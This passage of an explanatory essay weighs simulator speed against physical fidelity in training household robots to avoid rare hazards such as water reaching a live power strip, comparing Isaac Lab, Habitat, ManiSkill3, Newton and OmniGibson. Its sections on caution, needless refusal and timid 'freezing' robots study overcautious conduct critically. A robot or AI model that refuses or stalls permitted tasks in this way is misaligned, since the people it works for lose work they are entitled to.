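# Simulation speed versus physical fidelity in training robots to avoid rare hazards

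## What a simulator computes, and what it means to learn caution

Robot simulators are programs that compute how a robot and its surroundings would respond to a command. Engineers train robots in them because mistakes break nothing and a computer can repeat the same trial millions of times. Computing power is limited, so designers must trade speed against physical detail. Fast simulators, such as Habitat and the Isaac environments that run on graphics processors (GPUs), simplify the physics or run thousands of copies of a scene at once, and can supply billions of training steps. Detailed simulators such as OmniGibson model liquids, cloth and heat, but run at tens of steps per second.

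Serious household accidents are rare, so a robot may need a very large number of trials to encounter one, which favours a fast simulator. But many of these accidents involve water, heat or breakage, which fast simulators tend to leave out. Whether speed or fidelity matters more depends on the hazard.

A household robot might have to pour water from a jug into a glass on a kitchen counter, occasionally with a live power strip beside the glass. Water that reaches the strip may short-circuit it, start a fire or give someone a shock. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda on accidents with AI systems, gives the similar example of a cleaning robot that may experiment with its mop but should never try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. British housing guidance lists electricity combined with water as a household hazard, and *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang,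 Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes this hazard from the guidance in its benchmark of dangerous household scenes for robots.

### One environment step

At each step of a simulation, the robot's controller chooses an action, and the simulator computes the result and returns the robot's next observation. This cycle is called an environment step. In a learning system, the controller is usually a neural network called a policy.

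OmniGibson's *Overview* sets out the order of events. The robot's control software first turns an action, such as "tilt the jug two degrees further", into commands for individual joints. The physics engine then advances the scene by one or more short steps, computing forces and contacts and moving every body accordingly. Next, the simulator handles object states, which are properties beyond position, such as temperature, wetness or whether an appliance is on. According to OmniGibson's *Object States*, it updates temperatures at every step but computes most other states only when a program asks for them, which saves time. OmniGibson's *Simulator* describes separate commands for physics and for rendering camera images, so the simulator can skip rendering for a robot that steers by joint angles alone. Finally, the task's code compares the new situation with the goal and returns a reward for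 progress, such as water in the glass. In safety work, it also returns a cost for harm, such as water on the strip.

Physics steps are shorter than environment steps because long physics steps make the simulation unstable. In Isaac Lab, a GPU-based training framework, the length of an environment step equals the length of a physics step times the number of physics steps in it (*Source code for isaaclab.envs.manager_based_env*). That number is about 25 in the benchmark of Chang and colleagues. A closing door can hit an animal and bounce it away within a single environment step, so the standard contact check, which ran only at the end of the environment step, could miss the collision. Chang and colleagues moved the check to the end of every physics step.

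Throughput is the number of environment steps that a simulator produces per second of real time, summed over all parallel copies. It determines which training runs are feasible. Each experiment in *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a GPU-based benchmark for safe learning, ran for 500 million environment steps. One such run would take about 193 days at 30 steps per second, but less than an hour and a half at 100,000 steps per second.

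The amount of simulated time produced per real second depends on the length of each environment step as well as the number of steps per second. Suppose a physics step covers 4 milliseconds and an environment step contains five of them, so the robot acts every 20 milliseconds. If a thousand copies together run 50,000 environment steps per second, they produce 1,000 seconds of robot experience per real second. With 25 physics steps per action, the same throughput would produce 5,000 seconds of experience and require five times as much physics. A throughput figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long a step is and how much physics it includes. Running copies in parallel also doesn't speed up any single scene. With 20-millisecond steps, each copy in this example runs at real-world speed, so a fire that takes three minutes to spread still takes three minutes to simulate, although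 a thousand such fires can be simulated at once.

### Images, motion and consequences

People who call a simulator realistic may mean that its images look like photographs, that its motion and contact are accurate, or that its consequences are. With accurate motion and contact, a jug has the proper weight and slips when the grip is weak. With accurate consequences, a dropped glass breaks, a towel on a burner catches fire, and spilled water soaks whatever it reaches. Physical fidelity refers to motion, contact and consequences, not appearance.

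A benchmark can simulate some aspects of a scene in detail and leave others out. In Chang and colleagues' scenes, a lit burner has visible flames, which the designers added by hand and which don't affect the physics. Objects move and collide under MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, but they are rigid and have no temperature, contents or damage state. Thirteen small spheres represent water. A box of tissues can sit on the lit burner indefinitely without burning, so the benchmark records harm as soon as the box rests there while the burner is on. The motion also needed correcting. With MuJoCo's default friction, a bottle lying on its side rolled 26 centimetres, and six scenes reached their harmful state while the robot did nothing. Human annotators who watched 100 episodes agreed with the automatic verdict on 98 of them. This is good evidence that the program detects the dangerous arrangement,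 but it doesn't show what would happen afterwards.

Other benchmarks also use contact as a stand-in for damage. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes vases that represent fragile objects and penalizes the robot for touching or moving one.

*NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (Gao, Pagnucco and colleagues, 2026) compares nine simulators and finds their capabilities similarly uneven. MuJoCo handles soft bodies and cloth but has no ray tracing, a technique for rendering realistic light. CARLA, a driving simulator, has strong sensor models and partial ray tracing but only rigid bodies. Isaac Sim receives the top rating for rendering and covers rigid bodies, soft bodies, cloth and fluids. One co-author works at NVIDIA, which makes Isaac Sim. The comparison has no column for heat, fire or breakage, which would matter to a buyer concerned about household accidents.

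OmniGibson, which builds on Isaac Sim, does cover some consequences. An object that passes a temperature threshold catches fire and then heats its neighbours. An object counts as covered in water once enough water particles touch it. But none of the 34 object states that OmniGibson lists represents electric current or shock. The jug can spill and the strip can get wet, but the designer has to write a rule for the electrical harm, such as a cost of 1 whenever the strip is both on and covered in water. A rich simulator makes such a rule easier to write because it already tracks the relevant physical states, but here the designer still has to decide that the combination is harmful.

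### Reward, cost and a limit

In reinforcement learning, a policy tries actions, the simulator returns rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely. A designer who can only set rewards must express safety as a penalty and guess its size. Ray, Achiam and Amodei explain in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too severe. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the same work, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. The remedy is to choose an acceptable collision rate and let the algorithm raise the fine until the car meets it.

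The usual mathematical form of this idea is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, its actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and the rewards. The constrained version adds a cost c and a limit d, and the learner looks for the policy π that solves

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

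where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, and E is the average over the episodes that π would produce. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, gives later events less weight. A task with several kinds of harm can have a separate cost and limit for each. For reporting, researchers often drop the discount and add up the cost over an episode: Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe when that sum, averaged over test episodes, stays below 25.

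Suppose the pouring robot incurs a cost of 1 in any episode in which water reaches the live strip, and the limit on the average cost is 0.01, or one wetting per hundred episodes. Because the limit applies to an average, the robot can meet it simply because the hazard is rare. If the strip lies near the glass in one episode out of a thousand, a robot that soaks it every time has an expected cost of 0.001, which is well within the limit even though the robot hasn't learned to avoid the strip. To prevent this, the designer would have to tighten the limit, put the strip into more scenes or change the constraint. For the last option, Ray and colleagues mention bounding either the probability that the total cost exceeds some amount or the average cost of the worst fraction of outcomes.

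*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) raises the deeper objection that constraints require somebody to describe the dangers beforehand, which is generally infeasible in a realistic setting. Ray and colleagues had a partial answer: an algorithm can learn cost functions from human judgements, and a cost for striking a person should carry over between tasks more easily than a reward for assembling a particular product. In a simulator, the objection still matters in practice because a cost can refer only to what the program represents.

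### Caution, refusal and timidity

Caution means acting to lower the chance of harm when warning signs are present, while still doing the task. A cautious robot that sees the power strip moves it away, or carries the glass to the sink, before pouring. On a clear counter, it pours at once. An observer has to see the robot in both scenes to recognise caution, because a robot that did everything very slowly might also keep the strip dry.

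Mohammedalamen and colleagues tested this conditional caution in a toy problem. A program earned 1 for naming a handwritten digit correctly and 0 for a mistake, or it could ask for help and always earn 0.25. After training on digits, it was tested on pictures of clothing. An ordinary reward-maximising learner asked for help on fewer than 2% of them. The alternative method trains many networks, which tend to agree about familiar pictures and disagree about unfamiliar ones, and improves the policy against the most pessimistic of them. When the policy was prepared for each picture separately, the most risk-averse version asked for help on 89% of the clothing pictures and only 2% of new digits. When it was prepared for all the clothing together, the 89% fell to 29%, so the result depends a good deal on the set-up.

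Refusing a task is different from doing it safely, but it is sometimes the right choice. Chang and colleagues test robots in 91 hazardous scenes where the task can't be completed safely, such as closing a microwave while a cat sits in the door's path. They add 12 harmless scenes with similar actions to catch robots that refuse needlessly. Pouring water can be done safely, so a robot that refuses to do it prevents the harm but fails at the task.

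In *IS-Bench*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) score household tasks on this principle. Their guidelines include moving electrical devices away before pouring water, and an episode is a safe success only if the agent completes the task and takes the necessary precautions at the right point. They also tried prompting models to list the risks before planning. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight model that handles images and text, this raised the share of safety conditions met from 42.0% to 67.9%. However, completed tasks fell from 66.5% to 49.1%, and safe successes rose only from 27.3% to 29.8%. Judging by the safety conditions alone would therefore greatly overestimate the gain in caution.

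A robot is timid when it takes more care than the signs of danger warrant. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) revisits the extreme form of this in robot navigation, the "freezing robot problem", in which the surroundings become so complex that the planner judges every path unsafe and the robot stops. In *Commonsense-Grounded Path Planning from Abstract Instructions*, Endo, Honda and Yonetani (2026) measure a milder form, how often the robot makes a detour on problems that don't require one. In their example, a robot may normally cross a wet aisle, but when carrying a cup of coffee it should go around unless there is no other route.

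Incompetence can also look like caution. OpenVLA is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions. It caused harm in only 1.1% of the hazardous episodes that Chang and colleagues ran, but it also completed none of the harmless tasks.

### Three questions about the water and the power strip

Test environments took some years to reach hazards of this kind. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) used grids of at most ten by ten cells. In 2019, OpenAI moved the problem to simulated robots that roll or walk through clutter. Household simulators then added more kinds of harm. *iGibson 2.0* (2021) simulated temperature and wetness as well as the usual motion and contact, and in *HomeLoop* (2026) a hazard keeps developing while the robot goes to look for its cause.

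Whether the hazard can occur at all depends on what the simulator computes. If the program fills the glass by changing a number, no water can miss the glass, so even a billion episodes will contain no spills. If it represents the water as thirteen spheres, a crude spill is possible. With a finer particle model, water can spread across the counter and reach a strip that the jug never passed over.

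Even a hazard that can occur in the simulator may occur too rarely for the robot to learn from it. If the strip is present in one episode in a thousand, a fairly skilled robot spills one pour in fifty, and every spill near the strip reaches it, water will reach the strip about once in 50,000 episodes. Higher throughput produces more of these accidents in a training run. Deliberately placing the strip beside the glass also produces more, without extra computation, but makes the danger seem more common.

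The lesson also has to hold on a real robot. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests learning about danger in simulation and then exploring more conservatively in the real world, because a simulator cannot perfectly capture many complex situations. How much the simulator's inaccuracy matters depends on what the robot has learned. If it has learned to move power strips away before pouring, that habit could carry over even from a very crude simulation of water, provided the robot recognises real power strips. But tilting the jug just slowly enough to avoid a splash depends on how the liquid behaves, so a policy trained with thirteen spheres as water may not work with real water.

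## How Habitat and GPU-parallel simulators gain speed, and what they leave out

Habitat, a navigation simulator that researchers at Facebook and several universities released in 2019, is fast because it computes little at each step. Its original version renders images of rooms in which only the robot moves, so it leaves out hazards such as knocking over a lamp. Isaac Gym, Isaac Lab, MuJoCo XLA and ManiSkill3 compute forces and contacts, and gain speed by simulating thousands of copies of a scene at once on a GPU. Isaac Lab can simulate the lamp falling, but not its hot bulb scorching the curtain it lands on.

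### Habitat and a training run of 2.5 billion steps

Habitat's first scenes were three-dimensional scans of real buildings. Each scan is one fixed surface with photographs laid over it, so the simulator mainly has to draw that surface from the robot's position. Moving the robot takes almost no computation because the motion is kinematic, meaning that the program computes no forces and shifts the robot straight to its commanded position, for example 25 centimetres ahead, as long as the way is clear. Savva, Kadian and colleagues (2019) reported in *Habitat* several thousand frames per second from a single thread and more than 10,000 from several processes sharing one GPU.

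Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues used this speed in *DD-PPO* (2019) to train an agent for 2.5 billion steps on 64 GPUs in under three days. The agent learned to reach a given point in unfamiliar buildings almost without fail. Each GPU ran its own simulators and its own copy of the policy, and the copies regularly averaged what they had learned. Training ran at roughly 10,000 steps per second, or about 150 per GPU. Habitat could render many times faster than that, which suggests that the neural network took up most of the time.

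Later versions of Habitat added movable objects and furniture with working doors and drawers. *Habitat 2.0* (Szot, Clegg and colleagues, 2021) reported more than 25,000 steps per second on eight GPUs. But the physics remained limited. Gao and colleagues list Habitat as simulating only rigid bodies. *Demonstrating GPU Parallelized Robot Simulation and Rendering for Generalizable Embodied AI* (Tao, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced ManiSkill3, marks Habitat as lacking realistic object physics. It also groups Habitat with OmniGibson among simulators that compute physics only on the CPU and run orders of magnitude slower than Isaac Lab. Navigation researchers can therefore consider a simulator fast even if people who train robot hands consider it slow.

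### Keeping the whole loop on the GPU

Neural networks run on GPUs, so a simulator that runs on a CPU has to exchange data with the GPU at every environment step. The GPU runs the policy to compute an action for each copy of the scene, then sends the actions to the CPU's memory. The CPU's cores divide the copies among themselves, and each core advances the physics of its copies one at a time. If the robots have cameras, the new positions go back to the GPU for rendering. The observations and rewards then have to reach the policy before it can compute the next actions.

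When the CPU runs the simulation and the GPU runs the policy, one often waits while the other works. With 4,096 copies and 16 cores, each core has to advance 256 scenes before the policy can continue. Images add a lot of data transfer if the program first collects them in the CPU's memory. Colour images of 128 by 128 pixels from 1,024 robots take up about 50 megabytes per step, which the program then has to send back to the GPU for the network.

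A GPU-parallel simulator avoids most of this exchange. It stores the positions and velocities of all the robots in GPU memory, in large arrays with one row per robot. The physics engine updates the arrays, a few operations then compute observations, rewards and costs for every robot at once, and the policy reads the results from the same memory. The technical report *Isaac Lab* (2025) credits Isaac Gym, NVIDIA's 2021 predecessor to Isaac Lab, with the first demonstration that a complex robot task could be learned entirely on one GPU. Training times fell from days to hours. Avoiding data copies explains only part of this gain, because the GPU also simulates thousands of scenes at once, while a CPU core runs them one at a time.

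Some work still passes through the CPU. In the version that *Isaac Lab* describes, a program can read and change the robots' positions on the GPU but must set masses, friction and joint properties through the CPU, so varying how slippery the floor is is slower than varying where the robot starts. Single-core CPU speed also matters. On a drawer-opening task, a workstation with one GeForce 5090 and a very fast CPU nearly matched a server with two RTX Pro 6000 GPUs.

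Running many copies together works best when the scenes are similar. Isaac Lab typically builds one prototype scene and duplicates it. When Tao and colleagues wrote, ManiSkill3 was the only framework that fully supported different objects, and different numbers of objects, in each copy. Isaac Lab can now put a cup in one copy and a glass in another, provided both belong to the same class of object. Such variety lets a robot train on counters with and without a power strip. All copies advance together, so one scene with many collisions can delay the rest, and accidents tend to involve many collisions.

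### What a camera costs

Isaac Lab's most realistic camera renders each robot's view separately. On an RTX Pro 6000, more than 48 of these cameras exhausted the GPU's 96 gigabytes of memory. Tiled rendering solves this by drawing all the views as tiles in one large picture, which lets the same GPU render views for several thousand robots. The images lose a little realism because the software that cleans them up is designed for a picture of a single view.

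A ray caster is simpler still. It measures the distance from the sensor to the nearest surface along a set of lines and ignores colour, shadow and reflection. The walking robots in Isaac Lab's benchmarks use one to sample the height of the ground every 10 centimetres within a patch of 1.6 by 1.2 metres. Such a robot can detect a step but probably not a puddle, since a film of water barely changes the height of the floor. It also could not detect that a burner is glowing. A simpler sensor can therefore leave out the warning signs a robot needs to act cautiously, even when the simulator computes the hazard itself.

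ManiSkill3 saves time by rendering with rasterisation, as most video games do, instead of the ray tracing that Isaac Lab uses. Tao and colleagues report that it simulates and renders more than 30,000 frames per second on some tasks. With 128 copies of a simple balancing task, ManiSkill3 used 3.5 gigabytes of GPU memory and Isaac Lab used 14.1. The memory saved can hold a larger neural network or more stored experience, of which 200,000 small colour images take at least 9 gigabytes. Tao and colleagues concede that the comparison is "not strictly apples-to-apples" because the rendering techniques differ. It also used Isaac Lab 1.2.0, according to ManiSkill's *Performance Benchmarking*, and Isaac Lab has since reached version 3.0.

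### Measured throughput

*Isaac Lab* calculates the throughput of a training run as

throughput = number of environment steps ÷ (simulation time + learning time)

The result is lower than the simulator's own speed because the denominator includes the time for updating the neural network. Isaac Lab's *Performance Benchmarks* gives both kinds of figure, in environment steps per second:

| Task | Copies | One RTX 4090, simulation only | One RTX 4090, with training | One L40, with training | Sixteen L40s, with training |
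|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 4,096 | 1,100,000 | 510,000 | 260,000 | 3,500,000 |
| Cartpole, seen through a camera | 1,024 | 50,000 | 32,000 | 21,000 | 260,000 |
| G1 humanoid walking on rough ground | 4,096 | 94,000 | 82,000 | 62,000 | 960,000 |
| Shadow robot hand turning a cube | 8,192 | 200,000 | 170,000 | 120,000 | 1,800,000 |

The RTX 4090 figures date from 2024 at the latest, and newer hardware is faster. *Isaac Lab* reports that eight RTX Pro 6000 GPUs running 16,384 copies reach more than 900,000 steps per second, training included, for a robot hand and arm that grasp and lift an object, and more than 1.6 million for an arm that opens a drawer. Neither robot uses a camera.

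The physics is the same in both Cartpole rows, but adding a camera cuts the simulation speed from 1.1 million steps per second to 50,000. Part of the drop comes from running a quarter as many copies, because images take up memory.

### Why a tenfold faster simulator doesn't train ten times faster

Inverting the speeds in the table gives the time each part of training takes. For a million steps of Cartpole without a camera, an RTX 4090 spends about 0.91 seconds on simulation. The benchmarks also time simulation and running the policy together, which implies that choosing the actions takes 0.19 seconds and updating the network 0.86, for a total of 1.96 seconds. A simulator ten times faster would cut simulation to 0.09 seconds and the total to 1.14, making training 1.7 times faster, and one that took no time would not quite double the training speed.

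The general rule is known as Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/k)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that is sped up, and k is how many times faster that part becomes. Simulation takes 46% of the training time for Cartpole but 87% for the walking humanoid, whose many joints and foot contacts require more physics computation. For the humanoid, a simulator ten times faster would make training about 4.7 times faster.

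With a camera, physics takes up very little of Cartpole's training time. A million steps take 31 seconds, including 20 for simulation and rendering together. If physics still takes about 0.9 seconds, as it does without a camera, making it ten times faster would speed up training by less than 3%. This estimate is rough because the versions with and without a camera run different numbers of copies.

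The same arithmetic also supports using detailed physics. Physics that took ten times as long to compute would make Cartpole without a camera train about five times more slowly, but would add only about a quarter to the training time of the version with a camera. A kitchen scene would slow down more, because Cartpole has some of the simplest physics of any robot task. Still, a household robot needs cameras to see power strips and burners, and when the simulator is already rendering images, adding detail to the physics slows training by a smaller proportion. Policies with billions of parameters take longer to run, which reduces that proportion further.

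Adding GPUs doesn't run into this limit in the same way, because each new GPU handles simulation, rendering and learning. Sixteen L40s train the walking humanoid about 15 times faster than one.

### What the fast engines approximate

Contact is the central approximation in rigid-body physics. When a jug stands on a counter with a gripper around its handle, the engine has to find forces at every point of contact that keep the objects from passing through each other and obey the laws of friction. It usually starts from a guess and improves it over repeated passes. Fewer passes save time but leave larger errors, which can make objects sink into each other or jitter. The legs of the humanoid Digit contain linkages that form closed loops, and *Isaac Lab* needed more passes to keep that robot stable. GPU engines may also reserve memory for a maximum number of contacts. A limit that suits ordinary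 grasping could be too low for a drawer of cutlery spilling across the floor.

Designers also simplify shapes. They often wrap each object in a convex outline, which has no hollows. That works for a box, but it seals the mouth of a glass, so a robot can't pour into it. A signed distance field avoids this problem by storing the distance to the object's surface at each point on a surrounding grid. PhysX, the engine Isaac Lab has used from the start, supports this method for precise assembly work.

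Deformable materials and liquids take more computing than rigid objects because they have more parts that move independently. A rigid jug needs one position and one orientation. If the water in it consists of 1,000 particles, 4,096 copies of the scene contain about four million particles, and each interacts with its neighbours at every physics step. The PhysX engine can simulate cloth, soft bodies and liquids, so it could simulate a spill. But the robots in the Isaac Lab benchmarks walk, balance poles, open drawers and handle solid objects, so we can't tell from the benchmark speeds how fast a thousand simulated robots would learn to pour.

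Heat is different because a simple rule that gives each object one temperature would take little computation, although simulating the spread of a real fire would take a lot. Ten objects in each of 4,096 scenes need only 40,960 temperatures, and a GPU can update an array of that size far more quickly than it can solve the contacts. *Isaac Lab* describes rigid, jointed and deformable objects, with no temperature among their standard properties. This probably reflects the needs of researchers working on walking and assembly more than any hardware limit. A designer who wants burners to be dangerous can add the temperature rule and keep most of the speed.

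### Newer engines

Several engines released since late 2024 are designed to run more of this physics in parallel. MuJoCo XLA, usually called MJX, was an earlier version of MuJoCo for GPUs and similar chips. It had no parallel rendering when Tao and colleagues compared simulators in 2024. NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics* reports that MuJoCo Warp, a newer GPU version, runs 252 times as fast as MJX for locomotion and 475 times as fast for manipulation on an RTX PRO 6000. These are the vendor's own ratios, given without the underlying step rates, but such a large difference suggests that MJX handled large numbers of contacts poorly.

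MuJoCo Warp is one component of Newton, an open-source engine founded by NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and Disney Research. Newton reached version 1.0 in March 2026. Its Vertex Block Descent solver simulates cables, cloth and rubber parts, and a separate solver simulates granular material such as loose ground. Newton can also spread contact pressure over a patch of surface instead of concentrating it at points, which better captures how an object twists in a gripper.

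Joining the solvers also introduces an approximation. In NVIDIA's example of a robot plugging in a refrigerator's water hose, the robot's solver runs first, using the forces that the hose exerted one step earlier. The hose's solver then uses the robot's new position. Each side therefore reacts slightly late. Shorter steps reduce this error but require more computation.

For cloth, NVIDIA's *Train a Quadruped Locomotion Policy and Simulate Cloth Manipulation* reports more than 300 times the performance of GPU-IPC, another GPU method, while still preventing the cloth from passing through itself or other objects. Humanoid.guide's *Newton v1.5.0 adds vectorized joint control for robot simulation*, citing the release notes, reports that version 1.5 of Newton added granular simulation that keeps parallel worlds isolated. Newton's documentation describes solvers for rigid, soft, granular and elasto-plastic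 materials (which keep a dent after bending), but none for liquids or heat.

These features reach robot trainers some time after they are added to the engine. NVIDIA introduced Isaac Lab 3.0 at the Conference on Robot Learning on 9 November 2026. Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, describes a shift in simulation from walking towards delicate tasks such as aligning gears and connecting cables. Before the launch, Isaac Lab's *Supported Features* still classed Newton as a beta and its cloth and soft bodies as experimental, with one task for lifting cloth and one for lifting a soft object. Only rigid-body simulation with MuJoCo Warp was classed as validated, and stacks of stiff objects could behave differently than in PhysX. Isaac Sim 6.2, released in late 2026, includes Newton 1.6.1 but keeps PhysX as the default, according to NVIDIA's *Release notes*.

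Genesis, an open-source simulator from December 2024, covers a wider range of materials. It simulates rigid robots, elastic solids, cloth, sand, snow, liquids and smoke, and can combine several of them in one scene, as Genesis' *Solvers* explains. A designer could use it to simulate the liquid that the pouring robot spills.

By late 2026, fast simulators can handle more than rigid objects. Cloth, cables, soft bodies and sand all run on GPUs, and PhysX and Genesis also offer liquids. There is less evidence of how fast they simulate these materials. The rates of hundreds of thousands of steps per second come from rigid robots handling rigid objects, and the published gains for softer materials are mostly ratios to some slower method. Someone planning to train a robot on a million spills can't use these benchmarks to work out how long it would take.

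### Comparing published speeds

Genesis also produced the most striking speed claim. The Decoder's *"Genesis" speeds up AI robot training with simulations 430,000x faster than reality* reported up to 43 million frames per second on simple simulations. Stone Tao, first author of the ManiSkill3 paper and so a competitor, criticised the tests. When pipe2devnull, a user of the forum Hacker News, summarised his criticism as a complaint about easier test scenes, Tao replied that the tests probably did use the same scenes for each simulator. He objected that they showed a robot arm touching nothing, simulated at low accuracy, and said the speed would drop significantly once a robot had to learn a real task. His objection is fair, because much of a simulator's computation goes into contact.

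Speeds vary widely even within one company's software. NVIDIA's *Isaac Sim Benchmarks* includes a warehouse scene with ten O3dyn robots, whose wheels have many moving parts. The scene runs at 31 to 35 physics steps per second on every machine tested, including servers with eight GPUs, because PhysX uses only one GPU per scene. Each step covers a sixtieth of a second, so the simulation runs at about half real-time speed. With only one to four O3dyn robots, the CPU is faster than the GPU. Isaac Lab uses the same physics engine for the walking humanoid and produces 94,000 environment steps per second, because it simulates simpler robots in thousands of small scenes.

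Steps also differ in length and content between simulators. NVIDIA's *Simulation* equates one second of computing on an RTX 4090 with about 27 minutes of experience for the walking humanoid. At the 82,000 steps per second in the benchmark table, each step lasts about 20 milliseconds. Wijmans and colleagues equated their 2.5 billion Habitat steps with 80 years of human experience, or about one second per step. By that measure, Habitat at 10,000 steps per second produces about six times as much experience per second as Isaac Lab's humanoid does at 82,000. But a second in Habitat contains one short glide or turn and one picture, while a second for the humanoid contains 50 decisions and the forces on every joint and foot in between.

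A designer choosing a simulator for safety training would do better to time the hazardous scene itself, with the cameras and policy the robot will use. The timing should include the moment when the jug tips over, because the contacts and moving particles multiply then.

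## How OmniGibson models fluids, cloth and object states, and what each costs

A Stanford-led team built OmniGibson to simulate the chores that people most want robots to do. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,461 people for *BEHAVIOR-1K* to identify those chores. Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor ranked highest, and recreation such as playing games ranked lowest. Their benchmark, also called BEHAVIOR-1K, defines 1,000 activities, mostly from the top of this ranking. More than half can't be simulated without liquids, soft objects and cloth. Habitat 2.0 could support only 23% of the 1,000 activities.

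These percentages are shares of chores, not hazards. A simulator with only rigid objects can support carrying a pan from the stove to the table, but it can't simulate the robot spilling oil from the pan.

OmniGibson runs its simulation in three layers. PhysX 5, NVIDIA's physics engine, moves solid objects, liquids and cloth. A set of rules then updates object states such as temperature. Finally, a "transition machine" replaces some objects with others, for example dough with a pie.

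### Water and cloth as particles

PhysX represents water as many small particles and cloth as a sheet of particles linked to their neighbours. At each physics step, every particle moves to a provisional position under gravity and its own velocity. The engine then corrects these positions in repeated passes, moving crowded water particles apart, returning linked cloth particles to roughly their proper spacing, and pushing particles back out of any solid objects they have entered. Finally, it calculates each particle's new velocity from the distance the particle actually travelled during the step.

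OmniGibson therefore needs no separate rule for spills, because particles that miss the glass land on the counter and keep moving. Similarly, a tea towel can snag on a drawer handle because some of its particles press against the handle while the links pull on the rest.

OmniGibson simplifies some effects to reduce computation. Dirt on a surface doesn't flow, and disappears when a suitable cleaning tool touches it. A spray bottle creates water only if its cone of spray overlaps a surface, according to OmniGibson's list of object states. This is enough to simulate cleaning a window, but not a mist of flammable cleaner drifting towards a gas flame.

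### Rules for heat, wetness and breakage

Most object states depend on simple thresholds. Li and colleagues give the following rules, and a designer can change many of the values for particular kinds of object:

| State | Condition |
|---|---|
| On fire | Temperature is above 300 °C |
| Cooked | Highest temperature so far has reached the food's cooking point but not its burning point |
| Burnt | Highest temperature so far has reached the object's burning point |
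| Boiled | Liquid's temperature is above 100 °C |
| Broken | Contact force exceeds a threshold for that kind of object |
| Sliced | A slicing tool presses with more than 10 newtons |
| Soaked | Object has absorbed more than 50 liquid particles |
| Filled | Liquid takes up more than half of the container's volume |

OmniGibson can also apply the rules in reverse to create a chosen state. To start an episode with a towel already burning, it sets the towel's temperature 10 to 50 degrees above the ignition point. It can place a plate on a table or freeze a piece of meat in the same way. This lets a designer start an episode with the hazard already present instead of waiting for it to occur.

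To save computation, the simulator tracks temperature only for objects that need it, such as an apple that a robot might cook. A table usually has no temperature, so a hot pan can't scorch it unless the designer adds that property.

Temperature depends on nearby sources of heat or cold. BEHAVIOR's *heat_source_or_sink*, part of the documentation for the current code, describes the conditions. A source may have to be switched on, its door may have to be closed, and the object must be either inside it or within a set distance. BEHAVIOR's *temperature* then adds the heat from all active sources and lets the object drift back towards room temperature. For one source, the calculation amounts to

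new temperature = T + Δt × [ h(S − T) + k(R − T) ]

where T is the object's temperature, S the source's, R the room's, h the heating rate, k the cooling rate and Δt the length of the step. Suppose a towel at 20 °C lies near a burner at 400 °C, with a heating rate of 0.05 per second. If we ignore cooling, the towel reaches 250 °C after ln(380/150) ÷ 0.05, or about 19 seconds. Cooling would delay this, and a high enough cooling rate would prevent the fire altogether.

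According to BEHAVIOR's *on_fire*, objects in the current code ignite at about 250 °C by default, rather than the 300 °C in the original paper. A burning object stays at its fire temperature until something cools it below the ignition point. In BEHAVIOR's *onfire_demo*, a lit stove ignites one apple, which then ignites another.

Real apples contain too much water to burn so readily. The temperature calculation doesn't include mass or moisture, so a paper tissue and a soaked towel at the same distance from a burner warm at the same rate. A designer can give them different ignition points, but wetting the towel doesn't delay ignition, and under this rule pouring water on it doesn't put out the fire. A robot could learn from such a simulation to keep towels away from burners, but not how long it has to remove one before it ignites or how to put out the fire.

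The breakage threshold also needs careful tuning, because the impact force depends on the length of the physics step. A 300-gram glass that falls 90 centimetres hits the floor at about 4.2 metres per second. If the engine stops it within one step of a sixtieth of a second, the average force is about 76 newtons. With steps a quarter as long, the force is about 300 newtons, so a threshold of 100 newtons would break the glass only with the shorter steps. Anyone who copies the rule into another simulator would have to retune the threshold, and a kinematic simulator would need a rule based on the height of the fall instead.

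Li and colleagues describe a broken state, but OmniGibson's current list of 34 states doesn't include it. Anyone training a robot to handle glasses carefully should check whether a dropped glass breaks in their version.

### Replacing dough with a pie

PhysX can't simulate the chemistry of baking, so OmniGibson produces the result directly. In Li and colleagues' example, dough inside an oven turns into a pie when it reaches a certain temperature. The version in BEHAVIOR's *Transition Rules* requires the right ingredients in a container, an active heat source and enough time. The simulator then replaces the ingredients in the container with the finished dish.

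Other rules work similarly. When an active slicing tool touches an apple, OmniGibson replaces the apple with two halves. Chocolate that exceeds its melting temperature becomes liquid particles. A washing machine removes stains and leaves everything inside it covered in water and saturated. OmniGibson checks a rule only if the scene contains the objects it needs, so it spends no time on slicing in a room with nothing to slice.

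The recipes describe successful housework much better than accidents. When a robot switches on a blender, the simulator removes everything inside and looks for a matching recipe. If it finds none, it fills the blender with "sludge". A spoon left in the blender would therefore turn into sludge instead of smashing the jar. A phone in the washing machine would get wet, but none of the listed rules would damage its battery. Users can add rules, but only for accidents they anticipate.

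Li and colleagues also left out activities that involve interacting with humans, because realistic human behaviour and movement are so difficult to simulate. The robot can boil a pan of water, but to teach it not to scald anyone, a designer would have to add a human figure to the scene and a penalty for splashing it.

### What each layer costs

Li and colleagues timed OmniGibson on one RTX 3080 GPU, running a single process. The robot stood still while the simulator computed the physics, updated the object states, checked the transition rules and rendered one image of 128 by 128 pixels per step. They then switched off features one after another. Dividing 1,000 by each speed gives the time per step in milliseconds:

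| Features | 81 objects, steps per second | 81 objects, ms per step | 621 objects, steps per second | 621 objects, ms per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
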